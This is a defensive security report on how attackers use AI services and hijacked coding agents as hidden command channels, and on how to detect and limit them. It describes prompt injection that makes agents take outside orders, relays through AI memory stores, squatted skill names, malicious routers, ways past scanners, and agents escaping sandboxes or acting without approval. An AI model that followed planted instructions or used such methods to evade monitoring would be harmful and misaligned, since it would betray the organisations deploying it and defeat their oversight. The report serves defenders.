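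Most llms.txt files pose little immediate risk because nobody reads them. The web analytics company Ahrefs found that 97% of the files on its customers' sites received no visits in May 2026. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests to the remaining files, with Claude Code the second most frequent among them. An unclaimed name probably matters most in documentation for popular developer products. Publishers can fix the problem themselves by checking that every name in their files exists and belongs to the right owner.

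### What marketplaces check

ClawHub told the HalluSquatting researchers in May 2026 that it runs automated security reviews, scans the files in each skill and blocks downloads of malicious releases. It argued that registering a false name is therefore not enough for an attack. It gave no figures for how many malicious skills these checks catch or miss.

The researchers registered the false names on ClawHub but published copies of the genuine skills under them, to avoid harming anyone who installed one. Their tests therefore showed that the marketplace accepted the names, but not whether its malware scanning would catch a malicious skill. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* cites other work, including a June 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits, as showing that simple techniques can get past such scanners. The MalTool results also suggest this, although Hu and colleagues tested scanners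 directly and not a marketplace's whole review process.

Checks on publishers are weak. According to Yuan and colleagues, ClawHub accepts publishers whose accounts are a week old, and SkillsMP automatically collects its more than 1.7 million skills from public GitHub repositories. That is too many for human reviewers to read.

*ClawdPwned* recommends cryptographic checks that a skill hasn't changed, and VirusTotal advises users to verify signatures where they exist. A signature would stop someone from altering an honest author's skill on its way to the user, but not a malicious author from signing their own work or an attacker from getting an official release system to sign malicious code, as happened with LiteLLM version 1.107.0.

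Reserving risky names looks more promising against squatting, and ClawHub said it was considering this along with stricter checks on names that resemble existing ones. Those checks would need to compare meanings or whole words, because Yuan and colleagues found that only 9.3% of invented names were close enough to a real one to look like a typing error. Models tend to repeat the same invented names, which helps attackers, but a marketplace can also prompt popular models itself and reserve the names that recur. A reservation on ClawHub wouldn't protect an agent that looks for the skill on GitHub, though, as Claude Code did in Yuan and colleagues' demonstration. GitHub told the HalluSquatting researchers that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour and not a security risk.

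## Detecting hidden channels in AI traffic

A malicious skill that gets past a marketplace's checks usually still has to contact its operator, as do most other implants and hijacked agents. Defenders can look for that contact on the machine, on the network, in the agent's logs and in the AI provider's records. An attack that is obvious in one of these places can be invisible in another.

### On the machine

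Security software on a laptop or server can record which program opened each connection. Microsoft published a query for searching these records alongside its analysis of SesameOp, the implant that exchanged messages through an OpenAI account. For each program that connected to OpenAI's API, the query counts the connections, the machines involved and the days on which the program connected.

An approved coding tool should appear on many machines on most working days. A program that appears on one server every day of the month and has no obvious use for AI is worth investigating. The search would probably find SesameOp, as well as malware that gets instructions from OpenAI's models. It wouldn't find CLOSEDQUORUM, which uses models from four other companies, unless the defender added those companies' addresses.

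File names are weak evidence because an attacker can give a program any name or, as with SesameOp, hide malicious code inside a legitimate program. Microsoft's products raise an alert for the technique that loaded SesameOp into its host program, but other threats can trigger the same alert.

Elastic, which sells search and security software, publishes a rule that checks more than the name. It applies when a common tool for running scripts, or an unsigned file in a place such as a user's folder or a temporary folder, looks up the address of a well-known AI service such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. This covers more kinds of malware, but it could also flag a developer testing a Python script. Palo Alto Networks' *Untrusted process contacted LLM API* describes a similar alert with a 30-day training period. The company rates it only "Informational", presumably because it expects most such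 connections to be harmless.

A search for API connections would miss Check Point's relay, which used the AI assistants' public web pages. MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface* notes that such malware may use a browser or a browser component embedded in another program. The record may then show only a familiar component visiting a familiar site, so the defender also needs to know which program started that component.

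Cisco Talos recommends looking for combinations of behaviour. Its researchers, quoted by Decipher, say that legitimate programs may contact DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini or the chat service Discord. Far fewer should contact several of these and also read the Windows process that holds login details, inject code into another program or set themselves to restart automatically. Checking for this combination should catch CLOSEDQUORUM if it runs as designed. It would be less useful against an implant that relays through one assistant, although reading stored login details is suspicious whichever services a program contacts.

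Talos has also released CAIRN, the toolkit used to find CLOSEDQUORUM (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It can help researchers find samples and write better rules, but a company would still need to monitor its own machines.

Darktrace's memory-store channel is harder to find by program name, because Anthropic's own Claude Code made the connections. The machine had other signs, such as the background service that kept starting new sessions. Zorz also reports that the agent generated 190 possible usernames and tried a stolen password against them. On a real network, this could produce a burst of failed logins, which many companies already monitor for reasons unrelated to AI.

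### On the network

Network equipment can monitor traffic from machines that have no security software, including forgotten servers. It usually records the destination, timing and volume of traffic, but encryption hides the content. Timing is weak evidence of a hidden channel, because legitimate agents also connect at regular intervals and a hijacked agent may connect only occasionally.

Upload volume can still help reveal data theft. The 1 GB upload in Darktrace's test was unusually large for a program that mostly sends text, so an alert based on upload size might have caught the theft even if it missed the attacker's commands. However, such an alert could also flag developers who upload large files for good reasons, and an attacker could avoid it by sending the data in smaller pieces over a longer period.

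Attackers can also disguise their own traffic as AI traffic. Akamai, a content delivery and security company, found a malware sample that hid its communications among requests to AI models. An analyst who dismisses everything that looks like a model request could miss this kind of malware.

Some companies decrypt and inspect their outbound traffic. This would have let them read the orders in Darktrace's test, which were in plain English, but not SesameOp's messages, which were encrypted separately. Inspection can also show which API key a request uses. An unfamiliar OpenAI key could have exposed SesameOp. Darktrace's test used the victim's own key, so the better clue would have been requests to a memory store from a company that didn't use memory stores.

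Defenders can't see from the company's network what happens beyond the AI provider. Even if they find a relay, that alone does not prove an attack. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that AI agents have also routed traffic through outside services with no attacker involved.

### In the agent's logs

A full agent log records what the agent read, what the model answered and which tools the agent used. It is the best place to look for signs of a hijacked agent because it should contain both the planted instruction and the later visits to the attacker's server. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommends that companies monitor prompts for this reason. The agent's own account is less reliable. MITRE's *AI Agent* warns that attackers may tell a hijacked agent not to report its actions to the user.

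Some agents already keep part of this record. Red Canary, a security company, shows a Gemini CLI log that stores a user's message with a session number and a time, and notes that Claude Code keeps its own history file. To investigate prompt injection, the defender also needs the tool calls and their results, because the hostile instruction may have arrived in a web page or a tool's output. The defender should promptly copy these records to another machine, since an intruder who controls the agent's machine may be able to edit or delete the originals.

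The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) reports that companies can now collect transcripts of Claude Code sessions centrally through Anthropic's Compliance API. The API doesn't cover local configuration, other companies' models or local hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). An attacker who plants a malicious hook might therefore leave little trace in the transcripts.

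Rehberger also recommends integrity monitoring, which compares configuration files and skills with earlier versions and reports changes. This could have caught the instruction he planted in OpenClaw's list of regular tasks. Ordinary memory files are harder to monitor this way because agents are supposed to change them. A skill that was already malicious when the user installed it could also pass, because there would be no change to report.

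Configuration changes can also reveal a malicious router. Security Arsenal publishes rules that detect commands redirecting an agent to a different model address and changes to the files where agents store these addresses. It warns that legitimate company gateways will trigger the first rule and advises adding approved gateways to an allowlist. This reduces false alarms, but the rule won't catch an approved router that is later compromised, as LiteLLM installations could have been after the malicious updates.

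A company that has both the agent's log and the provider's transcript can compare them. A command that appears only in the agent's log may have come from the router. People who buy access from a reseller usually can't make this comparison, because someone else holds the account with the provider.

### At the AI provider

A provider can compare activity across accounts and customers. In Darktrace's method, for example, the operator and the victim's agent used the same key from different places, which Anthropic could in principle notice. However, a developer who works from home or through a VPN can produce the same pattern.

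Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, argues that a provider's rule against malicious use matters only if the provider can recognise suspicious patterns, distinguish them from legitimate security work and respond quickly. He notes that the evidence on CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't show what any of its four providers can see, or whether any of them has detected it.

In the SesameOp case, OpenAI acted after an outside company, Microsoft, shared its findings. Microsoft published few details from OpenAI's records, and other companies can't tell from them whether the same account had communicated with their machines.

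Attackers can make a provider's view less useful by dividing their activity among several providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe this problem in a 2026 advisory, in which they accuse Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The advisory isn't about command channels, but the agencies say the companies spread requests across several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point, and switched routes automatically when someone tried to block them. CLOSEDQUORUM's design has a similar effect, since each provider receives only the questions sent to its own model.

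MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* describes commercial resellers that distribute traffic across different accounts and cloud platforms, and warns that the mixture can make malicious activity difficult to detect. A provider may see hundreds of customers as one busy reseller, and would need the reseller's records to find the customer responsible.

Providers also publish reports on attacks they have disrupted. Vectra AI's *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* discusses GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the operator of an espionage campaign the company made public in November 2025. The operator connected Claude Code to penetration-testing tools and let it scan networks, collect passwords and move between machines, while a person set the general direction. This was a real attack that hit government and critical-infrastructure targets.

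Vectra describes the individual techniques as unremarkable. The attack stood out because the operator left so much of the coordination to the model. A victim could have detected the scanning and the movement between machines without knowing that AI was involved. Anthropic could see the coordination more easily because the attacker was using Claude. Vectra sells network detection, so it emphasises the value of that approach, but its argument holds here because an attacker who uses AI still leaves the traces of an ordinary break-in.

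These reports can arrive too late to prevent an attack. ReversingLabs, a malware analysis company, says it identified and classified malware weeks before Anthropic published a report on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US and UK governments link to Russian intelligence. ReversingLabs has an interest in showing it was first, and a provider may act or warn victims privately before it publishes. Even so, a company that waits for public reports before it searches its own machines could lose weeks.

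The most useful thing a provider can share quickly is probably an identifier that customers can search for, such as an attacker's key or a distinctive request. Only companies with suitable logs could use it, and Neely also raises the problem of sharing warnings without exposing customers' data. Warning the affected customer privately avoids much of that problem, but a provider may not know who the victim is. In SesameOp's case, for example, the account belonged to the attacker, not the victim.

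### What each kind of advice would catch

No single measure covers every mechanism. The "would miss" column lists examples and isn't complete.

| Advice | From | Would help catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the programs that contact OpenAI's API | Microsoft | SesameOp, or malware that queries OpenAI's models | Check Point's relay through web assistants |
| Look for contact with several AI services together with password theft or code injection | Cisco Talos | CLOSEDQUORUM and similar implants | A hijacked agent that uses one service and its owner's normal access |
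| Check which keys reach stored text, and whether customers can see what agents write there | Darktrace | The memory-store channel | A channel through the attacker's own account |
| Monitor prompts | Rehberger | Agents that take orders through prompts | An implant that runs separately from the agent |
| Monitor configuration files and skills for changes | Rehberger | Planted tasks and altered skills | A skill that was malicious from the start |
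| Keep a list of all installed agents | Rehberger | Agents nobody approved, or that need urgent updates | An approved agent that someone has hijacked |
| Look for changes to an agent's model address | Security Arsenal | Redirection to a malicious router | An approved router that turns hostile |

Most of these searches would miss GhostSocks, the proxy in the fake OpenClaw installers, because it doesn't contact an AI service. The same is true of the implants in the botnet that a criminal ran with Gemini CLI. Ordinary malware detection and a search for unfamiliar outbound connections would be more useful for both.

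Rehberger also recommends that, after an alert, a company be able to immediately switch off an agent and replace its credentials, preferably automatically. If an agent was hijacked, the company should save the prompts and planted files before cleaning the machine, or it may never learn how the attack began.

### How MITRE classifies these channels

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks that involve AI systems, has separate entries for several of these channels, giving investigators common labels for them. AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) closely matches Check Point's method. AI Agent (AML.T0108) covers cases where prompt injection makes the victim's own agent fetch and carry out an attacker's commands.

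The remaining entry, MITRE's *AI Service API* (AML.T0096), covers commands and results hidden in an AI service's normal API traffic. It cites SesameOp, but its emphasis on using infrastructure already on the victim's system fits Darktrace's test better, because SesameOp brought its own API key and its own code for contacting OpenAI.

ATLAS also distinguishes techniques used in real attacks from those that have only been demonstrated. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists the maturity of AI Service API as "realized" and that of AI Agent as "demonstrated". These labels match the public evidence on SesameOp and on agents controlled through prompts.

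The entries describe the attacks well but offer little help in detecting or stopping them. PromptRiskDB lists no mitigations for AI Agent. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to the files, connections and other traces they involve, but it lists none for AI Agent or AI Service API.

### Why most alerts can be false

No detector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to come with measured true-positive and false-positive rates for command channels hidden in real AI traffic. The searches from Microsoft, Talos and Elastic are reasonable responses to known techniques, but they also lack these measurements.

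The closest detectors with measured results address different problems. Parssegny and colleagues tested theirs on Cobalt Strike traffic, and Liu and colleagues tested an anomaly screen on artificial data representing commands that a router had altered. Neither result shows how well a detector would distinguish a hidden channel from the normal traffic of an office running many coding agents.

Even a good detector would struggle if compromised machines were rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices that use AI services, and attackers have compromised 5 of them. A detector catches 95% of compromised devices and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

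- Real alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

The company should therefore expect about 105 alerts, of which about 5 are real. Each alert has a 4.5% chance of being real. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, reviewing all of them takes about 35 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one harmless device in roughly 2,100.

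The program's name can serve as a second signal. Suppose the company investigates an alert only if the traffic came from a program that it doesn't expect to use AI. Assume that such programs produce 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. The company would then investigate about nine alerts, of which nearly four would be real. The analyst's work would fall to about three hours, but the company would miss one more compromised device on average.

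The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Harmless devices with unusual traffic may belong to developers who write their own scripts, and those scripts may also be unfamiliar programs. In that case, many more than 5% of the false alerts would pass the second test. If all five attackers worked through an approved copy of Claude Code, as in Darktrace's test, the second test would remove every real alert.

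| Situation | Expected real alerts | Expected false alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector alone | 4.75 | 99.95 | 4.5% |
| Unexpected program also required; 5% of false alerts remain | 3.8 | 5.0 | 43% |
| Same, but 30% of false alerts remain | 3.8 | 30.0 | 11% |
| Same as the second row, but attackers use only approved agents | 0 | 5.0 | 0% |

Using the program's name to prioritize alerts would be safer than using it to discard some. The company could then check approved agents for other signs, such as unexpected memory-store activity or a sudden attempt to log in to many accounts.

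A high laboratory score can mislead for the same reason. The F1 score that Parssegny and colleagues used depends partly on how much of the test traffic is malicious. The detector in this example would have an F1 of 0.97 in a test where half the devices were compromised, but 0.09 at the hypothetical company, where one device in 2,000 is compromised. A useful evaluation would report both error rates and test the detector on ordinary traffic from people who use agents heavily.

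### Prompt logs and privacy

Prompt logs can contain sensitive data as well as evidence of an attack. Employees give agents source code, customer records and sometimes passwords, and may ask an assistant about their health or a dispute with their manager. A complete log collects all of this in one place, where an intruder or a curious administrator might read it.

Recent evidence suggests that prompts already reach people who shouldn't have them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts for AI providers and waited to see whether anyone tried to use them. The campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which specialises in private processing. Planting fake secrets in their own prompts could help companies detect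 a provider or router that leaks data, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden command channel unless somebody used a secret.

A company can reduce the privacy risk by restricting who may read full prompts and deleting them sooner than other records. It could keep tool calls, file changes and network destinations for longer, after removing passwords where possible. These records show much of what an agent did, but may not show why. The attackers behind SesameOp had been inside their victim's network for several months before Microsoft investigated. If a hijacked agent went unnoticed for that long, a 30-day prompt log would no longer contain the instruction that started the attack.

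Providers face a similar trade-off. Miller also discusses private inference, in which the provider uses attested hardware, much as the AEGIS router does, so that it can't read its customers' prompts. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a system. This would protect customers from some leaks, but it could prevent a provider from searching prompts for a known attack, unless the protected program did the search itself. The provider could still monitor accounts, timing and volume. Private inference would make very little difference to detecting a channel like SesameOp, because OpenAI already couldn't read those orders.

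## Limiting what agents can reach and do

Unlike detection, preventive controls limit the damage even when nobody notices the attack in time. They restrict where an agent can connect, what it can open and which actions it can take in response to outside text. All of them cost money or make agents less convenient to use, and none covers every attack.

### Egress control

The simplest way to limit what an agent can reach is a firewall or proxy that blocks connections to any destination not on an allowlist. It should sit outside the agent's machine, because an agent with a shell may be able to change settings on that machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends denying agents network access by default where possible, then opening only the connections a task requires through allowlists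 or "service-aware" proxies.

An allowlist works well against an implant that needs to contact its own server, like the one Rehberger installed through Google's Jules. The main drawback is upkeep, since a coding agent needs package libraries and documentation, and a research agent may need sites nobody can predict. Giving each agent its own list helps, because a mail assistant then doesn't get access to all the sites the programmers need.

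An allowlist doesn't stop attackers from using a permitted domain as the relay. SesameOp exchanged messages through OpenAI, the hijacked Claude Cowork agent uploaded files to Anthropic's domain, and Rehberger left instructions for ChatGPT on GitHub. The list controls which company receives a connection, but not whose account is used or what the connection is used for. Before adding a domain, an organisation should check whether strangers can store text on it or make it fetch pages for them.

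An inspecting gateway can apply narrower rules because it decrypts and reads each request. It could allow only the company's own account with an AI provider, which would have blocked the Cowork upload and requests using SesameOp's unfamiliar key. It could also allow requests to the model while blocking memory stores and file uploads on the same domain. That would have blocked Darktrace's channel, which used the victim's own key, but the rule is practical only if the company's staff can do without those features.

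The gateway can read everything the agent sends, including passwords, so an attacker who takes it over gains much the same access as a malicious API router. Some programs also don't work through a gateway, and someone has to update its rules when an AI provider adds a feature. Even if the rules let an agent read websites but not post to them, the agent can still leak data through the addresses it requests.

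### Account and fetch limits at AI services

Only the AI company can change how a public assistant behaves. Requiring a login, as Check Point recommends, would stop the relay its researchers demonstrated. An attacker could then register accounts or use one the victim had already logged in to. Providers have often taken months to notice abused accounts, so a login requirement won't help much unless they act on abuse promptly.

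How well restrictions on page fetching work depends on who is instructing the assistant. Anthropic limits which addresses Claude's web tool may open, which makes it harder for a malicious page to send the assistant to another address. These limits don't help when malware is the user, because the malware can supply any address itself.

A stricter service could limit its assistant to stored copies of pages already in a search index. The assistant would then never contact the attacker's site during the conversation, so the site would receive no data from the infected machine. The attacker could still send orders through an indexed page, but only slowly. Ordinary users would lose access to new pages and private documents, which is a serious drawback in a product people use to look things up.

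### Isolating the machine and its credentials

Isolation means running the agent in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains only what the task requires. If a web page tricks the agent into installing malware, the malware can't read the rest of the employee's laptop. Deleting the environment after each task also removes any malware inside it. A proxy like GhostSocks would be less useful to an attacker on a rented cloud machine, because the attacker's traffic wouldn't appear to come from a home or office.

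Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises separating the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend placing agents where they can't write to their own logs, which would preserve evidence after a hijacking.

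The agencies advise giving each agent its own identity and replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends. A company can also keep the keys outside the agent's environment and have a proxy add the right key to each approved request. Malware in the environment then has no key to steal, but it can still send requests through the proxy, so the agent remains a possible confused deputy.

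Isolation also has to cover memory. If a new environment loads the old task list, it also loads any instruction an attacker planted there. Even if everything else is isolated, an agent that works on company mail still needs access to that mail.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control records where each piece of data came from and limits what that data may influence. The idea is much older than AI agents: Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. In a simple version, the user's request is trusted, while emails, web pages and tool results are untrusted. Any value calculated from other values inherits the lowest level of trust among them:

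trusted(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = trusted(x₁) ∧ … ∧ trusted(xₙ)

A policy then lists the decisions that require trusted data, such as who receives an email or which command the agent runs.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the starting point for much of the current work on agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Priya the document she requested in her last email. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

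1. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find Priya's last email, work out which document she wants, and send it to her.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the document's name. This model has no tools, so hidden instructions in the email can't make it act.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the policy.

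If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the agent won't follow it, because the plan has no such step. But the email can still influence which document the agent picks, so an attacker posing as Priya could ask for a confidential file. To block this, the policy has to check whether Priya is allowed to read the file.

CaMeL is well suited to stopping prompt-only command channels. These channels depend on the agent turning text from an attacker's page into new actions, and under CaMeL that text can't add steps to the plan. The protection fails if the agent saves the text to memory without recording its source, because in the next session the agent may treat it as the user's instruction.

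*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) reviews related systems, including f-secure, which applied information-flow control to agents before CaMeL did. Among the later systems, FIDES makes the planning model consider secrecy and trust labels. SafeFlow extends labels to groups of agents and can undo a failed series of actions. DRIFT isolates suspicious instructions before they are stored in memory, and AgentArmor analyses an agent's recorded actions as if they were a computer program. The review compares the systems' features but gives no common test of how well they work.

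The main drawback of information-flow control is reduced flexibility. Many useful tasks require an agent to choose its next step after reading something untrusted. A coding agent, for example, reads an error message and then decides what to try, so it may be impossible to write a complete plan in advance. The developer must then relax the policy or ask a person to approve the exceptions. Information-flow control also does not protect against a malicious router that rewrites the plan, or against harmful code inside an approved tool.

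### AgentGuardian: rules learned from normal use

Writing a policy for every tool by hand is slow. AgentGuardian, which Abaev and colleagues built at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, learns one by watching the agent during a trial period. It records which tools the agent uses, in what order and with what inputs. It then groups similar inputs and has a model turn each group into a general pattern, such as files of a certain type in a certain folder. The rules also limit working hours, processing time and the amount of text. Once the trial ends, the agent may make a tool call only if both conditions hold:

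allowed = (sequence of tools seen in the trial) ∧ (inputs fit at least one learned rule)

Abaev and colleagues tested this on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they used 60 harmless tasks to learn the rules, then tested 40 more harmless tasks and 10 that broke the rules.

| | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
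| Harmless tasks wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Harmless tasks that failed because the model made a mistake | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

The last row covers cases where the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools and AgentGuardian flagged the result. Abaev and colleagues reasonably count these separately from false alarms, but a user would still have seen 14 of 80 harmless tasks fail, about one in six.

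Catching 18 of 20 violations is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. The published examples also look easy. The research assistant examples include malformed email addresses and a year in the future, and the IT support examples openly ask the agent to run a suspicious command. They don't resemble the work of a patient attacker who hides instructions in a web page and keeps each action within the normal pattern.

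People need to review learned rules because the rules can allow more than intended. One published rule is supposed to restrict an agent to text files in two folders, but a third option in its pattern matches almost any text file. Rules learned from only 10 tasks were even looser and effectively accepted any text.

The trial period must also be free of attacks. If an attacker had already planted a regular check-in, AgentGuardian could learn it as normal. Because the system enforces its rules through LiteLLM, a malicious LiteLLM release like the ones in March and October could switch the checks off.

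### ToolGuardian: vetting tools and their combinations

AgentGuardian watches how an agent uses its tools, but a tool can do something harmful that its inputs don't reveal. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) checks the tool first and then each use of it. Deochake works for SentinelOne, which sells security software.

ToolGuardian gathers evidence about a tool from its description, its requests to the operating system, its behaviour in a simulated run, and its source code. It converts the evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool reads files" or "this tool contacts an undeclared address". It then applies explicit logical rules to these facts to reject the tool, restrict it, admit it with a warning, or admit it freely. The same facts always produce the same decision, and a person can see which rule caused it.

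The test used eight harmless MCP tools and eight malicious ones. One of the malicious tools secretly sent beacons while running legitimate commands. Each row adds a layer of evidence to the row above.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Malicious tools restricted | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| System requests added | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
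| Simulated run added | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Source code added | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Descriptions alone were useless because the malicious tools kept the descriptions of the harmless ones they imitated. The simulated run gave the best result, 88% accuracy, but at that stage ToolGuardian restricted all eight harmless tools as well as the two malicious ones it hadn't rejected. Those two would have been safe only if the restrictions blocked what they were built to do. With source code, ToolGuardian detected one more malicious tool but also rejected two useful ones with powerful features.

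The second check looks at the task and what the agent has already done. For example, a database tool and a GitHub tool may each be harmless alone, but ToolGuardian blocks a workflow that would copy database records into a GitHub project. An allowlist that permits GitHub would let the same records through.

ToolGuardian classified all 20 test workflows correctly. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the workflows together with the rules, so the perfect score mostly shows that the rules work as intended. Conventional code and an AI model given full instructions also got all 20 right. Without its rules about combinations, the conventional code allowed four harmful workflows. The AI model got 75% right with shorter instructions. The published scores imply that 14 of the 20 workflows deserved blocking, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 70%.

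The logical rules take almost no compute to run, but experts have to write and maintain them. The AI model used about 3,300 tokens per decision, so checking a request that involves 200 tool calls would take roughly 670,000 tokens.

### Human approval

A person can recognise that an action makes no sense even if no rule forbids it. But in Anthropic's experiment, people became less attentive as the number of requests grew.

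The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible, but a browsing agent's user would get too many requests if every outbound connection needed approval. Approval works better for rare events, such as a first message to a new recipient, a new scheduled task or a new destination for company data.

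The approval request should also show the command itself, not just the explanation, which a malicious router can fake. Requiring approval doesn't suit an agent that works overnight, unless the agent stops and waits until morning.

According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the NCSC wants organisations to choose the level of oversight before any technical control. The options range from a person acting on the agent's suggestions to the agent acting alone. The more freedom an agent has, the stronger the other controls need to be. For instance, removing the human from a scheduled task is easier to justify if the agent can't send anything outside the company.

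### Shutdown switches and credential rotation

A shutdown switch limits how long an attack lasts. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. If an attacker controls the agent through prompts, cutting the connection to the model ends that control at once, because the agent can't act without it.

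An ordinary implant that the agent installed earlier will keep running after the agent is stopped, so the switch that stops the agent should also be able to disconnect the whole machine. Someone also has to be willing to use the switch, and a manager who expects blame for interrupting a business process may wait too long. An article in New Business recommends naming responsible people before the agent connects to real systems and making sure they are "empowered and incentivised" to step in.

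Replacing credentials cuts off an attacker who has copied them. If the Amazon credentials stolen through LiteLLM in October had expired after an hour, most would have been useless by the time the attacker tested them, although malware still on a machine could have stolen fresh ones. Replacement should be automatic where possible, because staff may not get round to it, as happened with the key that let the attacker into LiteLLM.

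### What governments recommend

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the five issuing countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise limiting agents to approved versions of approved tools, and forbidding them to change their own privileges. The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations but doesn't estimate how much any of them reduces risk, so it gives a small organisation little help in deciding where to start.

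The NCSC published its own interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. Formal guidance will replace it. Heaton highlights its warning against relying on a model's built-in safety features, and Gray Swan's results on prompt injection support that warning. In advice first published on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells individuals, too, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

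The joint guidance refers readers to two more general frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tells organisations to bring their agent controls into line with the first, *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020. Under zero trust, a system checks every request and doesn't trust a machine merely because it is inside the company network. For an agent, this means checking permission at each action, since an attacker can hijack the agent long after it logs in. The second, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary.

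Neither the joint guidance nor the NCSC's interim advice creates a legal duty or a penalty for ignoring it, but existing law still applies. A company that exposes customers' data through an agent may have broken data protection rules, whichever recommendations it followed. A customer or regulator can also make the advice binding by writing it into a contract or a rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance expectations will rise and suggests that organisations keep records of what they did to reduce risk. The firm has an interest in giving this advice, but such records would also help investigators after an attack.

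### An agent that reads mail, browses and runs code

A hypothetical assistant runs on an employee's laptop. It reads and sends company mail, browses the web, runs code and remembers things between sessions. It uses a skill from a public marketplace and reaches its model through a reseller's router. The agencies advise keeping agents away from sensitive data, and this assistant has far more access than that advice allows, but many people want an assistant like this.

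Without controls, an attacker could hijack the agent with an email, install an implant, hide malware in the skill or alter commands at the router. The table adds one control at a time.

| Control added | What it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Egress allowlist | Implants and skills that need the attacker's own server | Orders on permitted sites; orders and stolen data sent by email |
| Inspecting gateway | Uploads to a stranger's account on a permitted service | Orders on public pages; email in both directions |
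| Disposable machine with no stored keys | Theft of the laptop's other files; implants that outlast the task | Misuse of the mailbox; instructions saved in memory |
| Information-flow control, including memory | Mail and web pages that try to choose recipients, commands or future tasks | Harmful code in the skill; commands altered at the router |
| Tool vetting and rules on combinations | Many malicious skills; suspicious sequences of actions | Skills that pass vetting; altered commands that look normal |
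| Direct connection to the AI provider | The malicious router | Skills that pass vetting; mistakes in the policies |
| Human approval for new recipients and scheduled tasks | Some of the remaining harmful actions | Anything a tired user approves |
| Shutdown switch and short-lived credentials | Continued use of the agent and its keys | Use of whatever the attacker has already taken |

Email is the hardest channel to block. An attacker can email instructions to the agent and have it reply with the results, without needing a website or private server. The first three controls don't prevent this because the agent needs its mailbox to do its job. Information-flow control is the first control that addresses the problem directly. A company that can't deploy it could let the agent draft messages but not send them, or let it write only to colleagues.

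If the user has to keep the reseller, an attested router could replace the direct connection. Marketplace scanning would catch some bad skills before they reached the company, and monitoring would help staff decide when to use the switch. The company would still need other measures against malware that uses a public assistant as a relay, because that malware never interacts with this agent.

The final table rates how well each control would work against the attack mechanisms, as researchers and investigators have described them. "Strong" means a well-configured control would stop most of the published versions, "partial" means it would stop some or limit the damage, and "little" means it would rarely help. These ratings are judgements based on how the attacks work, since nobody has tested all the controls against all the attacks.

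| Control | Public assistant as relay | AI storage as relay | AI-directed malware | Hijacked agent | Malicious router | Malicious skill or installer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress allowlist | Strong if the assistant isn't listed | Strong if the service isn't listed | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Inspecting gateway | Strong if it enforces company accounts | Strong | Partial | Partial | Little | Partial |
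| Account and fetch limits at the AI service | Strong | Little | Little | Partial | Little | Little |
| Isolation of machine and credentials | Little | Partial | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Information-flow control | Little | Little | Little | Strong | Little | Little |
| Tool policies | Little | Little | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
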